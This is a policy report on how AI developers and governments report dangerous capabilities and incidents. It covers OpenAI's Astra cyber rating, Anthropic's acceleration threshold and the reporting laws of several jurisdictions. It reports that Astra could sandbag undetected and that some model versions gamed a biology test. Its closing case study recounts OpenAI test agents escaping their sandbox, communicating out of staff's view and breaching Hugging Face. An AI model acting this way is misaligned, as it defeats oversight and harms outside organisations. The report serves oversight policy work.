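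This was unusually quick, and OpenAI was right not to wait until it was certain. But the announcement contained no test results, and everyone received the same few paragraphs. OpenAI promised to test the model with government agencies but did not name them, give a date, or say whether any agency had been told before the public.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber skills. Anyone who first learned of the danger from the August announcement had 27 days to prepare.

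The evidence for the rating was strong but hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warns that Astra may have memorized some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one it recalled.

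OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without any hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

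Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest category, which use real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. Whether Astra met that definition depends on what counts as hardened and how many systems are enough, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

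UK AISI, a government body, published its own evidence on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

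By then GPT-6 Astra had been available for 89 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The centre could have given the same advice in August, when OpenAI first suspected the danger. It may have lacked the evidence, which is a good reason to send a government the test results along with the warning.

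### Anthropic's research: a threshold met by expectation

The second case concerns how fast a company is improving its own models. AI that speeds up AI research can lead to other dangerous abilities sooner than governments expect, leaving them less time to prepare.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold for this in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of improvement doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can meet the threshold before it has measured one.

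Outsiders learned about the acceleration in stages:

- **August:** Anthropic published a risk report putting the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97.
- **October 26:** Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
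- **November 2:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 5:** METR published its findings. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.
- **November 10:** Anthropic told investors that it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

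A day before that last filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research. But an official who read only the earlier statement would have been badly misinformed about that direction.

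Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the known recipient of the notice was the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to protect investors. Anthropic may have briefed security officials privately, but securities law produced a faster public disclosure than the safety policy did.

The filing also gave officials little information, since it did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw more evidence but could not publish all of it, because Anthropic had redacted material, including forecasts, that might help other developers move faster. It is reasonable to keep such material from competitors, but there is less reason to keep it from a government office that can protect secrets and would need the forecasts to judge whether a threshold based on expectations has been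 met.

It is also hard to decide when a notification deadline should have started. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months before the November 10 filing, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean against this. A November report could have been on time if the deadline had started with Anthropic's formal decision, but a deadline triggered by a measured factor close to 2 would have required Anthropic to notify the government in the summer, while its staff were still debating whether it had crossed the threshold.

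### Two proposals for an outside channel

Researchers proposed ways to report such findings well before these cases. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts the process for reporting software flaws. Dual-use capabilities can both help and harm, such as skill at finding security flaws. Developers, outside testers and other researchers would send evidence of them to a coordinator in the US government, some because they were required to and others voluntarily. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies able to prepare.

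Reporting a dangerous capability differs from ordinary vulnerability disclosure mainly in who has to prepare. In ordinary disclosure the vendor repairs its own product, but when a model becomes good at hacking, much of the repair work falls to the people who run the systems it could attack. OpenAI reported the individual flaws that the model found in the Astra tests to the maintainers of the affected software, as is customary, but it had no equivalent routine for reporting that a model could now find and exploit such flaws by itself.

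*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should receive which information. Only governments would learn about a developer's current and planned training runs, which are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangerous capabilities, near misses and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive them, so that no company could benefit from its competitors' openness while keeping its own findings secret. The line between the two kinds of information isn't always clear, because a new way of controlling a model may also reveal how to make a better one.

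Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to a government recipient that can keep secrets, understands the technology, has the authority and resources to act, and is independent enough to act impartially. Few offices meet all four conditions. In June 2026, CAISI had the technical knowledge, but the Commerce Secretary had the legal power. They suggest that cyber findings might go to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. That would bring in the right expertise, but a developer whose model is dangerous in both fields would need to know whom to call first.

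Governments and companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, an executive order from President Biden required developers to give the US government safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information about threats, flaws and "capabilities of concern". The agreement resembles the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues recommended. However, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how it is used unclear, and saw no public evidence that xAI shares such information with others.

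CAISI's voluntary agreements and the NSA's classified tests let American officials look for dangerous capabilities themselves, and new laws in California and the EU require some reports. But neither CAISI nor the NSA has publicly taken on the full role of the coordinator O'Brien proposes, which would accept evidence from anyone and warn the people who have to prepare.

### Why one company's tiers don't match another's

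A coordinator that received reports from several companies would have trouble ranking them because the companies use different criteria. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber describes what a model can do on its own. Anthropic's research threshold describes how fast a whole company is progressing. Google DeepMind's promise depends on the risk left after safeguards, and xAI's rule depends on whether that risk is acceptable. An official who knows that Astra is Critical can't infer from this whether Claude Mythos 5 is more or less dangerous, because Anthropic doesn't rate its models on OpenAI's scale.

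*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), by fifteen researchers connected with a meeting at Oxford University, proposes common tiers based on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In its example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make them unacceptable. Each tier would have its own required protections. Companies that use different tests could still report their results in the same terms.

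Some risks are much easier to estimate numerically than others. Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates could work for cyber attacks, because organisations already record many attacks and have long experience of estimating the damage. There is no comparable record for loss of control. Where numbers are too uncertain, they would use a set of agreed scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that happens in full and lower tiers for partial versions. They would use tests of capability alone only if scenarios didn't work either.

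The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who wants to misuse it, and whether they can get past its safeguards, so even good estimates of its capabilities would not be enough to assign it a tier. Governments usually know more than developers about hostile groups, so they would have to supply some of the information. A model could also move up a tier after release if someone discovered a new jailbreak or a skilled group of attackers appeared, and the developer might then have to report to the government on a model it hadn't changed.

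The Oxford proposal includes a safety buffer, a margin that puts borderline cases in the higher tier. The margin would be wider where tests are less accurate and the possible harm is greater. A 5% buffer on Anthropic's research threshold would have lowered the trigger from 2 to 1.9. METR's figure of 1.97 would then have been enough for a report in August, without anyone having to settle whether the true value was above or below 2.

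Common tiers would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should decide that, although companies mostly do so now. In the meantime, governments can at least compare models by giving every company's models the same test. UK AISI expects to test models from other developers after its work with Astra. If it uses Zero Energy again, officials could compare the models' hacking skill directly, whatever each company calls its tiers.

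### Uncertain tests and too many reports

The main objection to early reporting is that the tests are unreliable. Memorization probably inflated Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities, as OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to do so. The company has had to set provisional thresholds for the most serious biological risks using its own judgement and outside experts' advice. It retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a variable's name.

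If companies report every worrying result, many reports will be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad reporting duties make important signals harder to notice could apply here too. But there are few frontier models, so an overwhelming number of reports is less likely than with jailbreaks.

Suppose developers test 20 new models a year for one kind of danger, and two of them are dangerous. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, officials can expect an average of 1.8 correct reports and 1.8 false alarms a year. Half the reports would be wrong, but there would be fewer than four a year. If developers instead had to report whenever they couldn't rule out the danger, they might catch 99% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 30% of the safe ones. Officials would then receive about seven reports a year, nearly three quarters of them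 false alarms. Testing for four kinds of danger at the same rates would still produce only about 30 reports a year.

These numbers are invented, and outside researchers could submit many more reports. Still, based on these figures, a specialist office could probably cope with early reports from the developers themselves. The harm from each false alarm is a more serious problem. If a preliminary report can lead to an order like the one in June, a company may avoid running the test. If the report leads first to a second test and some quiet preparation, a false alarm does the company little harm.

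Waiting for harm would avoid false alarms but might leave no time to prepare. Caputo and colleagues expect minor cyber attacks to come before major ones, because weaker systems will be breached first. Those minor attacks could serve as a warning, so it makes some sense to watch for them in cybersecurity. But AI abilities can improve suddenly. An agency that judged the danger by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been unprepared for the two Astra models. With biological weapons, the first successful misuse could itself be catastrophic.

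The best time for a first report is therefore when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached an agreed threshold, even if it still doubts the result. The developer and the government could agree in advance which tests and scores start the reporting deadline. For a model's ability to accelerate research, where measurements lag behind events, they would also need to agree which forecasts count. The detailed results could follow once the recipient had a secure way to receive them. OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of reaching this point, so a deadline of two or three days for a private notice to one agency would be easy to meet.

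## What must developers report by law, to whom and how soon?

OpenAI chose to announce in August 2026 that Astra might be dangerous, but most reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong. California and the EU already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. These laws set fixed deadlines for a first report that range from 24 hours to 15 days. Their definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines, because they leave out some of the findings that governments would most want to know about.

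### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
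2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

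The condition about human oversight excludes a lot of misuse. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step while it helps him shut down hospital networks across the country. On a literal reading, the developer has nothing to report, even if the damage passes $1 billion, because a human supervised the attack. Yet officials feared this kind of misuse from the Fable 5 jailbreak.

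Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments made to address opponents' concerns limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The resulting triggers fit poorly with the law's opening findings, where the legislature explains that timely reports will help the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge". The emergence of a capability is not one of the four triggers.

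SB 53 also exempts risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim the exemption by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic's severity scale has a similar rule that a jailbreak adding nothing scores zero, but it compares the jailbreak with other AI models as well as ordinary tools.

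A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. Fifteen days is a long time to produce so little information, especially as the developer doesn't have to establish the cause first.

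If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell "an authority" suited to the case, such as the police or a public safety agency. The law doesn't name the authority, so the company has to work out whom to call during the emergency. The rule also applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company that discovers a user preparing to release a pathogen with its model's help would presumably call the police at once, but SB 53 probably doesn't require the call, because nobody has been hurt yet and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

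Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the closest SB 53 comes to an early warning, since the state can learn about a model that the public has never seen. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and a dangerous result could be almost three months old when the state receives it.

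These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish anonymised information about incidents every year. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company a serious incident involved.

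All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reprinted by Public.Law, covers only large developers. They can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

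The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own safety framework. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, that this makes the promises in a framework legally binding. This could be useful for building a ladder, because if a developer agreed tiers and deadlines with a government and wrote its own commitments into its framework, California could enforce them without passing another law. The developer could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies might also promise less once breaking a promise can cost them money. A phrase such as Google DeepMind's "we aim to share" would give the Attorney General very little to enforce.

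### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Its definitions of critical safety incident and catastrophic risk match California's almost word for word, so the act has the same gaps.

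New York's deadline is stricter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report "within seventy-two hours from a determination" that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning enough facts "to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose staff read logs on Monday morning that show a model secretly disabling its monitoring, but managers don't agree until Friday that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident on Friday and had 15 more days to report it. In New York, if the logs were clear enough, the report would be due on Thursday. This assumes that the earlier of the two starting events applies, which the text doesn't specify, but the second would achieve little otherwise.

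New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California. Other reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers also send that office quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and they need its agreement to follow a different schedule. In California, developers only have to tell the state which schedule they have chosen.

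Some of New York's less noticed provisions would help with an escalation ladder. The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires each large developer to file the names and contact details of a first, second and third person who will answer official inquiries. In June, Anthropic and the White House disagreed about whether officials had been able to reach the company's chief executive. A list of three contacts would have been easy to provide and would have prevented that dispute.

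The office can also consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. This power might let it ask for reports of severe jailbreaks or stolen weights without a new law, although a developer could object that such a rule exceeds the legislature's definition of an incident. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

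### The EU's deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". As Kodama and Chen explain, this normally covers models available in the EU and trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

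The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) replaces "without undue delay", which could mean a day or a month, with specific deadlines. Companies can choose to sign the Code as a recognised way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed the safety chapter by January 2026, while Meta had declined.

| What the model was involved in | Initial report, counted from awareness of the model's involvement |
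|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "not later than two days" |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | "not later than five days" |
| A person's death | "not later than 10 days" |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | "not later than 15 days" |

The deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the company can't wait for its investigation to prove it. "Exceptional circumstances" can excuse a late report, but the Code doesn't define them.

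The Code gives a company twice as long to report a death as a stolen model, perhaps because outsiders can do more to contain some incidents than others. Grid operators can isolate a failing network if they hear quickly, and a security service may be able to trace stolen weights. But a death can be the first of many, and the Code has no shorter deadline for a danger that is still growing. A company would have ten days to report a continuing threat to life in the EU, but only 24 hours in California and New York if the threat met their definition.

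The Code divides reporting into three stages. The initial report describes the incident, the harm, the known chain of events and the company's response. It also includes any action the company recommends to the authorities, which is unusual in a reporting rule and would be valuable in an escalation ladder. The root cause analysis can come later, and the company can mark details as not yet known. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

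Suppose a developer learns on March 1, 2027, that its model helped cause a severe blackout. It must send the first report by March 3 and an update by March 31. If it resolves the incident on May 1, it has until June 30 to send the final report. "Resolved" means that the developer has taken measures to put right the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the incident is resolved.

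In November 2025 the Commission published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* describes the Act as not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to count as serious. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported. Fischer and Presta thought it arguably fell outside the definition, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that similar incidents in future may not be.

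Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, and includes indirect effects. The draft covers AI systems other than general-purpose models, so it is only limited evidence of how the AI Office might judge causation for those models.

### Reports to the EU before anything goes wrong

Signatories of the Code also have to tell the AI Office about risks that haven't caused an incident. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must give the office a Model Report with its test results, its estimates of the risks, and its reasons for considering them acceptable. The European Commission allows no redactions except those required by national security law. That exception could matter for American developers if the US government classified some of their test results.

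The Model Report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons would no longer hold. Such a condition is close to a trigger agreed in advance. For example, a developer could write that its case for releasing the model depends on nobody finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If somebody then found one, the developer would have to update the report. The AI Office could press for precise conditions when it reviews the report, before either side knows which conditions will be tested.

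The deadline for these updates is much weaker than the deadlines for incidents. A developer should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. It then has five business days from its own internal approval of the new version to give the AI Office access, so slow approval delays the report. For its most capable models, a developer must normally provide an update at least every six months in any case.

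### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above California's $1 million. In serious cases, the office can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

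The fines are for breaking the Act. A signatory that misses the Code's five-day deadline has broken a voluntary commitment, and the AI Office would still have to show that it failed to report "without undue delay". The missed deadline would be strong evidence of that, but a company that never signed the Code could dispute what the phrase means from the start. Kodama and Chen note that such companies must demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

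The office seems in no hurry to impose fines. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Starting with informal talks makes companies less afraid to report bad news, but it also means nobody yet knows what the penalty for a late report will be.

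### China and South Korea

China's closest equivalent is a set of rules on cybersecurity incidents in general. Under measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than those in the West, but they apply to events such as leaked data, failed systems and large financial losses, so a dangerous test result would not count. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does cover advanced AI. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science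 ministry. The Act itself sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

### The rules side by side

| Law | Trigger | Starting event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
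| California and New York, imminent danger | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
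| EU, Code of Practice | Serious incident, sorted by type of harm | Awareness or reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None of its own; fines under the Act |
| China, incident reporting measures | Serious cybersecurity incident | Discovery | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace authority, or sector regulator and police | Set by general cybersecurity laws |
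| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Continuing risk management duty | None | None for a single incident | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |

A company that operates in several jurisdictions could prepare for the shortest applicable deadline and send nearly the same first notice to each authority. The reporting triggers are harder to combine, because the same finding can require an emergency report under one law and no report under another.

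### A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an outside tester shows a large American developer a universal jailbreak that works for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company's logs contain no sign that anyone else has used it.

California law doesn't require the developer to report the discovery. Nobody has been harmed, and the only category of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm covers a model deceiving its developer, whereas here a person tricked the model. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the quarterly summaries cover internal use, not public products. New York's definition leads to the same result unless its new office adopts a broader rule.

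The EU's incident deadlines don't apply either, since the jailbreak hasn't led to any of the listed harms. It would probably count as a near miss under the Code, which has no deadline for near misses, though one can be a reason to update the Model Report. If the developer needs until Thursday, April 15, to repeat its risk assessment and approve the update, the AI Office must have access by April 22, more than seven weeks after the tester's demonstration. A developer that considers its original reasons still sound might not update the report at all.

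The tester might inform the public sooner. If she is one of the independent evaluators that signatories must give access to, the company normally can't delay her publication by more than 30 business days. It can ask for a longer delay if publishing would materially increase the risk, as it probably would with a universal jailbreak.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't close this gap, because it requires vulnerability reports only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese and South Korean rules don't require a prompt report of a jailbreak that nobody has used either. So if a developer learned that its main protection against biological misuse had failed, none of the laws in the table would set a fixed deadline for telling a government.

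A law could require developers to report only universal jailbreaks that provide serious help in an agreed list of fields. This could close the gap without making every minor jailbreak reportable.

### Stolen model weights

On the same Monday, a second developer finds that an intruder copied the weights of its best model. The developer doesn't know who has them, and nobody appears to have used them yet.

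The EU Code explicitly counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and its definition includes unauthorised access as well as copying. Signatories therefore seem to have until Saturday, March 6 to file the first report.

A reluctant company might still argue that it need not report stolen model weights until the theft causes harm. The Code's deadlines are for serious incidents, and its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions where the two conflict. The Act's definition requires one of the listed harms, and a theft may not have caused any of them yet. Because the Code specifically mentions stolen weights, it more naturally covers thefts that haven't yet caused harm, and a signatory would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading. But a company that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act to follow, so it could more plausibly wait for harm before reporting.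 The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that the theft of a frontier model's weights is always a serious incident.

California and New York require a report on the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals use the stolen model in an attack six months later and someone dies, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the connection. By then the weights may have been copied many times, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved. Securities rules may separately require a listed company to inform investors, but informing investors does not replace telling a security agency.

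Whether a developer must report that its model's weights were copied depends on who copied them. If the model itself copies them out of the company by deceiving the people who monitor it, the developer probably has to report this in both states, because that category doesn't require an injury. No report is due if a foreign intelligence service copies the same weights, though this may well be worse, since a hostile government would know what it wanted to do with them.

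An American developer could therefore have to report a theft from its California offices to EU regulators within five days, even though its home state's AI law required no report. Both states could fix this by deleting the condition about death or injury from the first category. Such thefts should be rare enough that the change would not overwhelm anyone with reports.

### Proposals in Congress

The main federal bills would create stronger oversight than the state laws, but none of them is law. In December 2026 the AI news site Transformer compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

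- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards in its revised version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

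All three would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would keep their duties in California and New York.

These proposals would change how governments learn about a finding. Evaluators inside a company could see a worrying test result at about the same time as its managers, and would depend less on the company's decision to report it. Approval before release would help with dangers that tests reveal in time, but it would not by itself settle what to do about a jailbreak found later that week, as happened with Fable 5. The regulator would still need severity tiers and a deadline that continues to apply after release.

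*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November proposal for common federal hazard levels, also isn't law, but it addresses the tiers more directly. If Congress adopted such levels, it could attach a reporting deadline to each, and reporting would no longer depend on an injury.

Developers and federal agencies may be able to set up a binding ladder without waiting for Congress. California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to those rules and meant to address catastrophic risk. A federal agency could publish a ladder as guidance, and the states could designate it. A developer that then opted in would break state law if it failed to meet the guidance. The ladder would have to cover everything the states already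 require, but it could also cover stolen weights and severe jailbreaks. California wouldn't require developers to send it the reports, but New York would require a copy of each one at the same time as the federal authorities received it.

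## What did the incidents of 2026 show about reporting in practice?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on July 21. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, and the laws then in force did not clearly require the company to report any of them.

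### What OpenAI knew, and when

The best evidence about the missed signs comes from the company itself, in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents use the internet without permission during training | One internal team |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Security responders |
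| July 5–7 | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system; they repair it, and testing resumes | Security responders and, on July 6, the supplier of the affected software |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' role | OpenAI's security team, then Hugging Face |
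| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand how the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in late May. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

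This makes it hard to decide when OpenAI "discovered" the problem. The table below applies three deadlines from the reporting laws to four possible starting events. It is only an illustration, since no law clearly covered the first three events and New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force.

| Starting event | Due after 72 hours | Due after 5 days | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees unauthorised internet use (about May 26) | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
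| Responders trace an alert to the test (June 27) | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| Responders find a compromised internal system (July 5) | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (July 20) | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more here than the deadline's length. A five-day deadline starting on July 5 would have ended the day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face, but one starting on July 20 would have ended almost two weeks after the intrusion was over.

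An earlier report might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem on July 5 and 6, and an official reading a short notice would probably have had no reason to doubt it. But the person writing the notice would have had to ask whether the agents had done anything similar before, and might have learned about the observation in May. The official could also have asked why OpenAI was resuming the tests after two days.

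A ladder's reporting deadline could therefore run from the moment any responsible employee sees that an agent has got past a control, even if managers have not yet agreed on what the event means. The voluntary definition of an "SI control incident" from NIST, the NSA and CISA would fit the events of July 5 well.

### Who told the authorities?

Hugging Face seems to have been the first to involve a public authority. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent system accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could not tell the police which developer was responsible.

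OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence while they were talking about the same intrusion. An office that received reports from both victims and developers might have connected the evidence sooner.

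OpenAI also reported the break-in to the EU AI Office. Euractiv confirmed this in September but did not say when OpenAI made the report. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that both developers had informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public". If this includes the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the Commission by July 21, about a day after it made the connection. That would be well within the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

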